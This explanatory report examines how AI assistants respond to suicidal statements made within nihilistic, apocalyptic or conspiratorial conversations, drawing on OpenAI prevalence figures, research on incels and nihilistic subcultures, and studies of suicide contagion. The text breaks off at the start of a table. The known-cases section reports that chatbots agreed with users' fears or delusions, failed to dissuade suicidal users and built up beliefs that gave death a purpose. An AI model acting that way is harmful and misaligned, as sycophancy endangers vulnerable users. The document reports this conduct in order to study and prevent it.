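# How AI Assistants Should Respond to Suicidal Statements in Nihilistic or Conspiratorial Conversations

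## What these conversations are and why they are hard to answer

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT sometimes write that they want to die, and some of them write it in the middle of a conversation about something much larger: a world without meaning, a civilisation about to fall apart, a hidden group that runs everything. Beliefs like these can feed suicidal thinking, and suicidal thinking can feed them. The assistant then has to answer a person who may be in danger and a view of the world at the same moment, usually with nothing to go on except text. (Anyone who is having such thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

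An invented message shows the pattern:

> "It's all rigged and the collapse is coming anyway. I'd rather be gone before it does. Don't send me a hotline, they're part of it."

In the middle sentence, the writer states a wish to die but mentions no plan. They may be having a bad evening or may have made a settled decision. The sentence before it gives their reason, which is that everything is rigged and collapse is certain, so there is no point in making an effort or waiting for things to improve. In the last sentence, they reject help before anyone has offered it, because of the same belief. If the people who rigged everything also run the helpline, an assistant that gives out the number is doing what the writer would expect an accomplice to do.

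That is why the obvious replies go wrong. An assistant that argues about whether collapse is coming stops addressing the wish to die and starts an argument the writer has probably rehearsed many times. Agreeing is worse, because it strengthens the writer's reason for dying. If the assistant ignores the worldview and offers a stock paragraph of concern, many people will take that as proof that nobody is listening.

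### Beliefs, delusions and the wish to die

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a plan. "I'd rather be gone" is somewhere near the passive end, although "before it does" hints at a deadline. Only a further question would establish where the statement falls in that range.

Nihilistic talk treats life, people or the future as worthless or doomed. Many people talk this way without being suicidal or ill, including some who have thought hard about it. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, held that suffering outweighs happiness in human life and still considered suicide a mistake. David Benatar, a contemporary philosopher, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, but treats whether an existing life is worth continuing as a separate question. So a person can accept a very dark view of the world without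 seeing it as a reason to die, though the writer of the example message treats it as one.

Conspiratorial talk attributes events to secret plotting by a powerful group. Belief in at least one conspiracy theory is common among people with no mental illness, and some conspiracies turn out to be real. American tobacco companies, for example, worked together for decades to hide what they knew about smoking. An assistant that treated every remark about a rigged system as a symptom of mental illness would be insulting and usually wrong.

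A delusion is a false belief that does not yield to evidence and is usually personal to the holder. This personal element is the most helpful feature for telling a delusion from a conspiracy theory. Whole communities share conspiracy theories, which tend to concern what powerful people are doing to everybody, whereas a person with a persecutory delusion typically believes that the plot has singled them out. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a clear case, a sample conversation in which the user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. "They're part of it", in the example message, is much less clear. It might express a general distrust of institutions, a bad experience with a crisis service, or the conviction that the people answering the phones are after the writer in particular. These call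 for different replies, but the reader cannot tell which one is meant from the sentence alone.

### How common they are

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Using a looser standard, it estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. About 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

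These tiny percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000.

The example message probably belongs in the message count, since it expresses suicidal ideation. It is doubtful that the person who wrote it would be counted in the 0.15%, because the message contains no explicit plan and its intent is arguable. The 0.15% figure, which made the headlines, may therefore leave out many people who write this indirectly.

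Conversations this rare are also hard to count. A detector that catches most of the conversations that matter will raise some false alarms, and because nearly everyone is safe, even a low false alarm rate produces many of them. Suppose that 1,500 users in a million show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector finds all of them while wrongly flagging one in five hundred of the others. It will flag about 2,000 people by mistake, more than it flags correctly. (These error rates are made up, and OpenAI's post gives none for its own system.) OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the results significantly and that its estimates may change materially, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

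OpenAI was late to start counting these conversations. When reports of disturbing conversations began to arrive, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company has released little data since. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* called the cases "uncommon, but critically important to get right" and gave no new percentage.

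None of these figures measures how often suicidal statements appear in nihilistic or conspiratorial conversations. OpenAI says that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, but not how many. The number who show signs of both suicidal intent and psychosis or mania in a given week could be anywhere from zero to roughly 560,000, the size of the smaller group. Even an exact count would miss most of the subject, because a person can believe that the system is rigged or that civilisation is finished without any sign of psychosis, and OpenAI's published categories don't cover those beliefs.

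### What has happened in known cases

There is no count of these conversations, so much of the public evidence consists of accounts of individual deaths, which reporters and lawyers have pieced together from chat logs and families' memories.

The earliest widely reported case involved a Belgian man in his thirties, a health researcher and father of two, who died in 2023. The account comes from his widow, who spoke anonymously, and from chat logs that reporters read for La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). About two years before his death, he put aside his doctoral thesis and began reading everything he could find about climate change. He withdrew from his family and became very religious. He came to believe that no human solution was left and placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. For his last six weeks, he talked day and night with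 a chatbot named Eliza.

Those conversations began as a fairly rational discussion of overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. La Libre found that the chatbot almost always followed his reasoning and never contradicted him, and its replies seemed to push him further into his fears. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. Later he suggested sacrificing himself if the chatbot would look after the planet. He told it about his suicidal thoughts, and it did not try to dissuade him.

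His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agrees. Their judgement deserves weight because they knew him, but it cannot settle the question. His anxiety began long before he opened the app. He had gone through a crisis about a year earlier, when his wife urged him to go to an emergency department and the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. The logs establish only that he reasoned his way from a widely shared worry towards his own death over several weeks, and that the chatbot went along with each step. Belga News Agency's *Belgian man dies by suicide after chatbot exchanges* reports that the chatbot's founder afterwards said the team was working on safety, and that the app began to show people who expressed suicidal thoughts a message pointing them to prevention services.

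The second case rests on a legal complaint, so its claims about the chatbot's conduct are allegations. A 29-year-old accountant in Alabama, the mother of a young son, died in June 2025. AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026) describes a lawsuit on her son's behalf that became public in July 2026. She had begun using ChatGPT for everyday tasks in December 2024. The complaint alleges that over the following months the chatbot isolated her from other people, persuaded her that she was a prophet, compiled her revelations into religious texts that dwelt on pain and sacrifice, and convinced her that her death would fulfil her destiny.

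Her lawyers blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which they call excessively sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The family wants damages and court orders that would force OpenAI to add protections, according to El Imparcial's *Una familia demandó a OpenAI por homicidio culposo* (2026). In *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman*, Dupré (2026) dates the filing to June and counts more than two dozen lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, financial loss or death. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

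The Belgian man's fear had a basis in mainstream science, although he took it much further, while the Alabama complaint describes a user with religious delusions about herself. In both accounts, the chatbot adopted the user's belief and kept building on it, and the belief eventually gave death a purpose.

A newer lawsuit involves conversations closer to plain nihilism. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that represents the family, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old boy with no history of mental health problems. The suit alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations over about three months, and that these convinced him that life is suffering and that he could not have a good one. Many respectable books express similar pessimism, and it involves no prophecy or hidden enemy. If the allegation is right, a system that checks for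 delusions could have scanned every conversation without flagging any. But this account comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and only the full logs can show whether ChatGPT acted unprompted.

Cases like these reach the public because someone died and their family came forward. When a conversation goes well and the person calls a friend afterward, nobody complains and the press doesn't report it. The public cases can therefore show how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often. They also involve people who were a danger to themselves, while in rare cases a person who has decided who their enemy is also intends to hurt others.

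### Three ways of answering

An assistant can respond to the example message in three broad ways, and it can combine them.

Refusal means declining to continue with the subject or the conversation. In a partial refusal, the assistant withholds harmful information but keeps talking with the person. OpenAI describes a similar approach, in which the assistant refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest with care. That approach does not cover the example message, because the person has not requested anything. There is no dangerous detail to withhold, so the assistant could only refuse by dropping the subject or ending the conversation.

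Redirection means pointing or connecting the person to help outside the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory of helplines elsewhere, according to *Helping people when they need it most*. The person who wrote the example message expected such a referral and turned it down.

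Engaged support means staying with the person, asking about suicide directly and helping them stay safe. It is more compatible with the message than the other two responses are, since the writer objects to hotlines but has not objected to talking. However, it also keeps the person in a long conversation with a machine, the setting in which the Belgian case went wrong.

OpenAI's sample reply to the user who feared the aircraft mixes the last two. It acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, and offers a short exercise to calm the panic. It then suggests contacting a friend, a doctor or 988, and ends by asking which part feels most frightening. Much of this would also suit the example message, but the plain correction would not. An assistant can confidently deny that aircraft steal thoughts, but "It's all rigged" is vague and partly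 political, and some of it may be true, depending on what the writer has lived through.

Clinicians do not fully agree on what makes a good reply either. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

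## How nihilism, grievance and conspiracy belief feed suicidal thinking

Most people who think the world is doomed or rigged never consider suicide, so such a belief cannot by itself explain the wish to die. Psychologists often look at how suicidal people see their place among others. The American psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the best-known account, the interpersonal theory of suicide, in 2005. In it, he links the wish to die to a few specific feelings. If a worldview makes someone more suicidal, it probably does so by causing those feelings or making them seem permanent.

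### The interpersonal theory of suicide

The theory begins with two feelings. Thwarted belongingness is loneliness and a lack of mutually caring relationships. Perceived burdensomeness is self-hatred and the belief that one's death would be worth more to others than one's life. Either can lead to passive suicidal ideation, such as a wish to be dead, according to *Examining the Role of Item Sequencing of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire‐15*. Active ideation, a wish to kill oneself, may follow when someone has both feelings and has lost hope that either will change.

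Even then, most people do not make an attempt. Joiner argued that a person also needs acquired capability, meaning less fear of death and more tolerance of pain. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* explains that this capability develops as painful or frightening experiences, such as childhood maltreatment or self-harm, gradually accustom people to pain and fear. An earlier suicide attempt may do the same.

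In this theory, hopelessness means believing that one will never belong or never stop being a burden. A person can despair of civilisation and still look forward to seeing their friends at the weekend. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of the Interpersonal Hopelessness Scale*, LeDuc, Marvin and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire for this kind of hopelessness on 595 American adults who had thought about suicide in the past year. Those who scored higher were more likely to want to die at the time of the study.

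A related idea is entrapment, the feeling of being stuck in a painful situation with no way out. It is central to a different theory, by the psychologist Rory O'Connor, in which people who feel defeated and then trapped come to see death as an exit. Unlike hopelessness, which can be mere resignation, entrapment includes a need to get away.

The evidence for the interpersonal theory is mixed. A meta-analysis of many studies supports it, but predicting who will attempt suicide is harder. In *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, researchers followed 308 psychiatric in-patients for 12 months after their admission for severe suicidal ideation or an attempt. The theory says that the combination of not belonging, feeling a burden and being capable of suicide should predict later attempts, but in this study it did not. Feeling a burden did predict them (odds ratio 2.34). Given one patient who later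 attempted suicide and one who did not, the burden score would correctly identify the one who did about 73% of the time. Nobody had tested the whole theory on adolescents when *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* reviewed the research.

In the example message, "It's all rigged and the collapse is coming anyway" expresses hopelessness and probably entrapment, and the remark about hotlines suggests that the writer feels cut off from people who might help. The writer doesn't mention feeling like a burden, the one feeling that predicted attempts in the in-patient study. They may still feel that way, and the assistant would have to ask to find out.

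### The black pill

Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are mostly young men who see themselves as unable to find a sexual or romantic partner. Many believe in the "black pill", the idea that a man's genes decide his looks, his looks decide his romantic life, and nothing he does will help. *Involuntary Celibacy* (Sparks, Zidenberg and Olver, 2022) describes it as the nihilistic successor to the "red pill", an older online belief that at least allowed for self-improvement. The paper cites a survey in which about 95% of incels believed in the black pill. *Incels and psychotherapy* (Bachaud, Thomas and Murphy, 2025) reports that 71.3% in the same survey thought their situation was permanent. This belief is almost exactly the hopelessness that the interpersonal theory describes, but incels see it as a biological fact.

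*The Dual Pathways Hypothesis of Incel Harm* (Costello, Whittaker and Thomas, 2025) reports the largest survey of incels to date, with 561 men in the United Kingdom and the United States. In the past two weeks, 21.6% had suicidal thoughts nearly every day (the period is given in *Predicting harm among incels*, the UK government's version of the study). Almost 39% had symptoms of at least moderately severe depression, and 48% gave the loneliest possible answer to all three loneliness questions. Half lived with their parents or grandparents and about 18% had no job or course of study, which Costello and colleagues connect with feeling like a burden on one's family.

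The suicide figure comes from one item in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. That item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, so it covers passive suicidal thoughts and thoughts of self-harm as well as a wish to kill oneself.

Other surveys used different questions and got different results. *What Does It Take to Make an Incel* notes that 47.8% of the 272 incels whom Anne Speckhard and Molly Ellenberg surveyed reported suicidal ideation. A forum moderator's poll is less reliable, at least as reported, because two papers describe its 67.5% figure differently. *Incels, autism, and hopelessness* (Tirkkonen and Vespermann, 2023) gives it as the share of respondents who saw suicide as a serious option if their lives did not improve, while *What Does It Take to Make an Incel* gives it as the share with depression. All of these samples consist of volunteers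 who accept the incel label, many of them recruited through forums, so they reveal little about lonely men in general.

Incels who still have hope seem to be less suicidal. Laplante and Boislard (2026) analysed 3,234 comments from three incel forums and found pessimism, powerlessness and suicidal ideation in the fatalistic comments, and optimism and plans for self-improvement in the hopeful ones. They also cite a survey that found a group of "hopers", who believed their situation was temporary and had low levels of suicidal ideation. The interpersonal theory would predict this, but a man who is less depressed to begin with will also find it easier to believe that things can change.

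The belief can also grow stronger with age. In *The days are long but the decades are short*, Coufal and Korpela (2026) read 19,453 posts by 43 forum users who presented themselves as older incels. These men treated each passing year as further proof that their situation was permanent. Some had set ages as deadlines for finding a partner, and took a missed deadline as proof too.

### Whether the forums make things worse

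Incel forums may do some good. In one survey that Sparks and colleagues cite, 58% of incels said the forums made them feel less lonely, 70% reported a sense of belonging and 75% felt understood. If loneliness drives suicidal thinking, forums that relieve it might protect people. But in a survey that Tirkkonen and Vespermann cite, 54.4% said the forums made them feel hopeless.

Both effects could occur in the same person. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *The psychology of incels*, suggests that forums relieve isolation for a while but also reinforce the belief that members will never have ordinary intimacy. Mohiyeddini presents this as a theoretical inference that nobody has tested directly. A man who starts to doubt the black pill may risk losing the only people who understand him.

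The best available data do not show a simple effect of exposure to incel forums on mental health. Costello and colleagues measured how much time men spent with other incels, how many they talked to and how much radical material they saw. Among the 377 who had used incel networks in the past year, heavier use was not associated with worse mental health, which is evidence against the forums making people ill in proportion to use. The forums may still be harmful, because comfort and harm could cancel each other out in the averages, and earlier research linked forum use to depression.

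It is also possible that the forums mainly attract men who are already suicidal. Coufal and Korpela say it is impossible to tell whether the self-hatred in incel ideology attracts distressed people or grew out of members' distress. Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot answer this. Researchers would need to recruit men before they join and follow them for several years, preferably alongside equally lonely men who never join. For now, the more cautious reading is that many men arrive in distress and the black pill gives them a reason to think it will never end.

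### Subcultures that glorify killers

Incels blame particular groups for their misery, but some online subcultures despise people in general. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, describes one of them, the True Crime Community, as a loose fandom that venerates mass killers whatever their cause (*The online landscape of subcultures of nihilistic violence*, 2026). ISD has linked the community to at least 15 school attacks or plots since January 2024. Most fans write stories, make art and become emotionally attached to dead or imprisoned killers, and rarely, if ever, call for violence directly.

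It is hard to know how much of the nihilism is sincere. "No Lives Matter" is both a slogan and the name of a violent group, and ISD warns that the nihilism may be branding as much as a real worldview. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, takes the despair more seriously. Its 2026 study describes core participants as lonely young people who lack purpose and see effort as useless. According to the study, they gain status by causing harm and sharing the evidence.

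Such a group could affect several of the risk factors in the interpersonal theory. It tells members that life is worthless and offers them belonging that depends on cruelty. Constant exposure to violent images might also reduce their fear of death. However, the theory is mainly about pain and danger that people experience themselves, and watching violence may not have the same effect.

The clinical evidence on members of 764, a violent online network, comes from a few criminal cases. The network's founder said he began harming himself at 11. A British member was 18 when he committed his offences, and the judge who sentenced him described a history of trauma, bullying, mental health difficulties and self-harm. Offenders who end up in court may not resemble the larger number of members who only post and watch, and arrest records cannot measure how many members have suicidal thoughts.

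### When another person is applying the pressure

Some people who make suicidal statements are being pushed towards self-harm or suicide by someone else. Members of 764 look for vulnerable young people, including those who are already suicidal or depressed. They often begin with sympathy, then blackmail their victims into hurting themselves. The interpersonal theory helps explain the danger. A lonely child finds somewhere to belong, repeated self-harm lowers their fear of pain, and the threat of exposure stops them from leaving.

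The Combating Terrorism Center counted 295 arrests linked to the Com Network, the wider set of groups around 764, in 33 countries between February 2020 and May 2026. The people arrested had extorted 1,747 victims. Among the 251 victims in the dataset whose age was known, the median age was 13. The true counts are probably higher because courts often seal cases that involve children.

This can happen even in support groups. *Violent Actors' Exploitation and Recruitment of Young People with Mental Health Concerns* (Daviess, 2026) describes an isolated and depressed 13-year-old boy in Seattle who posted on a mental health chat server because he wanted friends. Several people brought him into a live chat and told him to kill himself. He died by suicide within a month. In another case, a man befriended a 13-year-old girl on a similar server, spent three months pressing her to harm herself, then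 travelled across the country and convinced her to attempt suicide.

An assistant that receives a bleak message from a teenager cannot assume that the teenager is expressing their own views. The words may repeat what a group has been telling the teenager, and someone may be waiting for proof that the teenager has obeyed. Daviess lists some outward signs, including sudden changes in behaviour, intense new online friendships, anonymous gifts and fresh injuries, but few of these show up in text unless the person mentions them. Shame or fear of punishment may keep victims quiet, particularly if the group has made them take part in harming others. The Combating Terrorism Center stresses that many people in these networks are both victims and offenders.

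### Feeling watched or targeted

Persecutory belief is the belief that others are watching, following or plotting to harm oneself. It ranges from ordinary mistrust to delusion. It can directly damage a person's sense of belonging, because they may suspect that anyone, including family, is working for the enemy. It can also make them feel trapped. A person who thinks a neighbour is spying on them can imagine moving house, but moving would not help if they believed their persecutors could read their mind.

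A conspiracy theory about the whole world may be easier to live with than a persecutory delusion, because believers can find others who share it. A persecutory delusion centres on the person who holds it, and that person is usually alone in believing it. The message "They're part of it" is more worrying if it reflects such a delusion.

People with schizophrenia, many of whom have persecutory delusions, die by suicide far more often than the general population. But that comparison can't isolate the effect of the delusions, because schizophrenia also brings depression, isolation, lost work and hospital stays. A fairer test would compare people with and without persecutory delusions who have the same diagnosis and similar levels of depression.

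The large incel survey offers evidence about a milder form, grievance shared by a group. Costello and colleagues measured ideology largely by asking who incels' enemies are and how much discrimination incels face. Men who scored higher tended to have worse mental health, as measured by a combined score for depression, anxiety, loneliness and sensitivity to rejection. Costello and colleagues suggest that the ideology and poor mental health may each worsen the other. They also cite research showing that incels greatly overestimate how much society dislikes them, so part of the grievance rests on a mistake that contact with other people might correct.

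*Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* reports that, in a sample of 205 people, those with stronger suicidal ideation also tended to be more motivated by revenge, more hopeless, lonelier and more likely to feel like a burden. These are correlations, and because the factors overlap, it is difficult to tell what the desire for revenge contributes on its own. Someone who has lost hope of justice may give up on everything else, or a person in deep distress may dwell more on past wrongs.

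Sometimes a user who describes being persecuted really is. A 14-year-old who writes that people online are watching and will ruin their life could be describing a delusion, but could equally be describing extortion by a group such as 764. Treating real extortion as a symptom would leave the child without help against the blackmailer.

### Death as an escape or a passage

Apocalyptic and religious beliefs can give death a purpose. Some people, like the writer of the example message, want to escape a coming catastrophe by dying. Others expect death to take them somewhere better or to accomplish something.

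In the escape version, people feel trapped because they believe that collapse is coming, nobody can stop it, and they have limited time to escape by dying. Older incels set a similar personal deadline by choosing an age by which they must have found a partner. Tirkkonen and Vespermann quote a man who had told himself that he would kill himself if he had no girlfriend by 18. Such deadlines can attach a date to a vague wish to be dead. However, belief in collapse does not always lead to suicidal thinking. Sparks and colleagues note that, for those with black pill beliefs, the fall of the present order is the one event that could improve their position.

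People who believe death is a passage to something else have less reason to fear it, and fear is one of the things that usually keeps suicidal people alive. Seeing the death as a sacrifice also makes the thought that others would be better off without them seem noble. The Belgian man who died in 2023 offered his life in exchange for the protection of the planet, and the Alabama lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman that her death would fulfil her destiny. Neither case can show that the belief caused the death, since both people may have been suicidal first and found a meaning for it afterwards.

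Both versions appeared in Heaven's Gate, a small American religious group whose 39 remaining members died together in 1997. They believed that the Earth was about to be wiped clean and they would move on to a higher level of existence. The case fits poorly with the interpersonal theory, because the members lived closely together and had a place to belong. Belonging may protect people only when the group wants them to stay alive.

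Religion in general is a poor warning sign for suicide. People who regularly attend religious services die by suicide less often than those who do not, and most major faiths forbid it. "God has a plan for me" is usually a reason to live, but it needs a closer look when the speaker believes the plan requires their death.

### How the worldview rules out help

These beliefs also give people reasons to refuse help, which is clearest on incel forums. Bachaud and colleagues read 100 threads about therapy (2,430 posts) on the largest incel forum and found no widely shared positive beliefs about therapy.

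One incel objection to therapy follows from the black pill. Members argue that if a man is miserable because of his face, talking cannot cure him, and they repeat the motto "no therapy for your face". They also describe therapy as a scam by drug companies, or as a way to sedate men and make them obedient. Many posters tie these claims to antisemitic conspiracy theories, while others blame "the system" or don't name a culprit. Incels call people who believe comforting illusions about dating "bluepilled", so when a therapist or anyone else offering help says that things could improve, they take it as proof that the person doesn't understand.

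Some of the distrust comes from bad experiences of therapy. Of 89 forum users who had been in therapy, 61 described it negatively and seven were satisfied, while the other posts were too vague to classify. Twenty-three said that someone had forced them to go, and none of them reported a good result. A survey of 274 incels, cited by Bachaud and colleagues, found that 51% had tried therapy but 6% reported an improvement. PsyPost's *Incels experience a complex combination of psychiatric symptoms* reports that in Speckhard and Ellenberg's research, 10.7% of those who had tried therapy felt better, 64.3% felt no change and 25% felt worse. Just over half felt that professionals blamed them for their situation.

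These figures probably make therapy look worse than it is, because they include only people who still identified as incels. A man helped by therapy might have dropped the label and left the forum before researchers could count him.

Forum users' practical fears are harder to dismiss. They worry about the cost, about a therapist reporting them to the police, and about ending up in a psychiatric hospital. Therapists sometimes alert the authorities when a patient seems dangerous, and hospitals can hold people against their will. The writer of the example message may once have called for help and had the police show up.

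The seven satisfied users kept their worldview and still thought therapy could do nothing about involuntary celibacy. They tended to seek therapy for a more specific problem, such as loneliness, obsessive-compulsive disorder or post-traumatic stress, and said it had helped with that.

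## Suicide contagion and protective messages

What people read or watch about suicide can affect their own risk. Suicide contagion is a rise in suicidal behaviour after exposure to another person's suicide or an account of it. Researchers also call it the Werther effect, after the hero of a 1774 novel by Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, whose suicide young men in Germany and elsewhere in Europe reportedly imitated. The opposite is the Papageno effect, in which an account of someone who got through a suicidal crisis makes other people less suicidal. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who wants to die when he thinks he has lost the woman he loves, until three boys remind him that he has other options.

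Nearly all the evidence for both effects comes from studies of newspapers, television, film and social media. These findings may not apply to an assistant answering the example message, because it is writing to one person in private.

### How contagion might work

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms for suicide contagion. Readers may identify with the person who died, especially if they admired that person. Repeated coverage may normalise suicide, making it seem like an acceptable or even inevitable response to trouble. Reports that describe how someone died may also teach readers about the method, which then comes to mind more easily in a crisis.

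Each mechanism would have different effects. If people only learned about suicide methods from coverage, it might change how people die without changing how many die. If identifying with the person who died matters, the suicides of much-loved entertainers should have a larger effect than those of little-known politicians.

Language that presents outcomes as inevitable may matter because suicidal people often think in all-or-nothing terms, a narrowing that psychologists call suicidal constriction. An article written in the same absolute terms could confirm that thinking. "It's all rigged and the collapse is coming anyway" is an example of such language that an assistant could easily echo.

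### What happens after news coverage

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. The review found 31 suitable studies, covering 1947 to 2016. None had a low risk of bias, and the main results are based on the 20 with a moderate risk.

In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies). The studies typically followed the population for 28 days. For comparison, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a 6% rise linked to the 2009 financial crisis, although over a longer period.

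When reports included the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies). Some of those people might otherwise have died by another method, but the rise in total suicides suggests that coverage does more than change which method people use. The 30% figure is not a comparison of reports that named the method with reports that omitted it, so it cannot show how many deaths omitting it would prevent. The increase is still the best reason in this research for an assistant to withhold information about methods.

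For suicide coverage in general, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which is close to zero and could easily be chance. However, only five studies looked at this, and they typically followed people for a single day. They also counted all kinds of articles together, so harmful and protective stories could have cancelled each other out.

The celebrity finding also has weaknesses. Results varied widely between studies, partly because the effect was larger for entertainers (17%) than for other celebrities (8%), which fits the identification theory. Small studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the average too high. Three of the 14 studies examined the death of the same actor, Robin Williams, and the estimate fell to 10% with only the best of the three included. Studies of this kind also cannot rule out that other events affected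 suicide rates in the same weeks.

An earlier review of 55 studies by the sociologist Steven Stack found an apparent contagion effect in only 36% of them, but it counted how many studies found a rise in suicides without measuring the size of the rise or weighing the studies' quality. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most support a causal link. Overall, the evidence for contagion is good for celebrity suicides but thin for ordinary coverage.

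### Stories of getting through a crisis

*Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), the first study of the Papageno effect, coded 497 articles about suicide from Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005. In the areas where each newspaper had many readers, it compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate about two weeks earlier.

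Suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had thought about suicide without attempting it, but only 26 articles had this as their main focus. Rates also tended to fall after a slightly larger group of articles, which the researchers called "mastery of crisis" articles, but the correlation was small (−0.11) and accounts for about 1% of the variation in how rates changed. Rates tended to rise after articles that repeated myths about suicide, referred to a suicide "epidemic" or used a lot of all-or-nothing language. The links with "epidemic" and all-or-nothing language were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other features of the articles.

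Suicide rates also rose slightly after articles that gave contact details for support services, though this link, too, fell just short of statistical significance after the controls. These articles often quoted experts who warned that social problems were getting worse, so the alarming content may explain the rise. The finding gives no evidence that a helpline number alone makes a bleak message safe, but it is not a reason to leave the number out.

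A study of newspapers and suicide rates cannot show whether the people who died, or did not die, had read the articles. Randomised trials can provide better evidence because researchers decide who sees which story. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) uses the original data from eight trials with 2,350 participants. Some participants saw a story of recovery, such as a two-page newspaper article, a video of about six minutes or a three-hour documentary. Others saw similar material on an unrelated subject, such as flu vaccination.

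The main analysis covered six trials of first-person or individual stories of coping, with 569 participants, all more vulnerable to suicide. Those who saw such a story had slightly less suicidal ideation afterwards than the comparison group (standardised difference −0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.04). A typical person who had seen the story would score lower than about 59% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

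The stories had no clear effect among all participants, vulnerable or not (−0.06). When the researchers added stories told by professionals or peers who were not describing their own recovery, the effect for vulnerable people shrank to −0.13 and could have been due to chance. Personal experience may therefore matter, but the two estimates overlap too much to prove it. The stories also had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

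"Vulnerable" usually meant scoring in the top half of the sample for suicidal ideation, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how vulnerable these people were. Only one of the six trials in the main analysis used a questionnaire designed to measure suicidal ideation. Four inferred it from people's reasons for living or beliefs about coping, and one used a test of automatic associations. No trial followed people for longer than four weeks, and several ended immediately after the story. All eight trials took place in Austria or Australia, and members of the team that pooled the results ran all of them.

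Later trials have had mixed but mostly encouraging results. Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, randomly assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video of a teenager who overcame suicidal thoughts by getting help, or an unrelated video. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, which summarises recent work, reports that such a video reduced suicidal ideation in this age group and made viewers more willing to seek help. In another Austrian trial, videos of LGBTQ+ people describing how they overcame difficulties slightly reduced suicidal ideation among transgender and nonbinary viewers. The effect seems to depend on the video and on who watches it.

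Recovery stories therefore seem safe for most mildly vulnerable people and slightly helpful to some, but this does not establish that they help someone in an acute crisis. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* points out that the early trials recruited from the general public or online. Someone who has set a deadline for dying may react differently.

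### What safe-messaging guidelines recommend

Guidelines for journalists from the World Health Organization and many national bodies advise against glorifying suicide, discussing specific methods or running repeated stories about the same death. They also encourage journalists to explain the role of treatable mental illness, tell readers where and how to get help, and make clear that suicide is preventable.

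These guidelines assume that a trained reporter and an editor will check a story before anyone reads it, but young people who post about a friend's death or their own suicidal thoughts have neither. *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents guidelines for conversations between young people on social media. The team developed them using the Delphi method, in which a panel rates proposed recommendations over several rounds and keeps those it agrees on. A team led by Jo Robinson updated the guidelines in 2023.

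The #chatsafe advice overlaps with the WHO's on describing methods, glamorizing suicide and offering hope. It also covers how to reply to someone who may be suicidal, so it fits an assistant's situation better than guidance for newspapers does. It encourages people to take the person seriously, ask directly about suicide and involve others who can help. A Delphi panel can show what experts and young people consider safe, but their agreement does not prove that a sentence protects anyone.

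Researchers have tested the #chatsafe social media campaign, which presents the advice in posts. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* reports that two evaluations found it safe, acceptable and effective. Both compared participants before and after the campaign. *Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention* explains that a randomised trial was needed because a pilot without a control group cannot separate the campaign's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers planned to recruit 400 people aged 16 to 25 and measure how safely and confidently they communicate about suicide online. The results were still awaiting publication when the youth participation paper appeared. Even a positive result would mainly show that young people write about suicide more carefully, and researchers would still need to find out whether the people reading their posts benefit.

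### Applying the findings to an assistant

The table below lists features that an assistant's reply might share with a media story, along with the evidence for each.

| Feature of a reply | Evidence from mass media |
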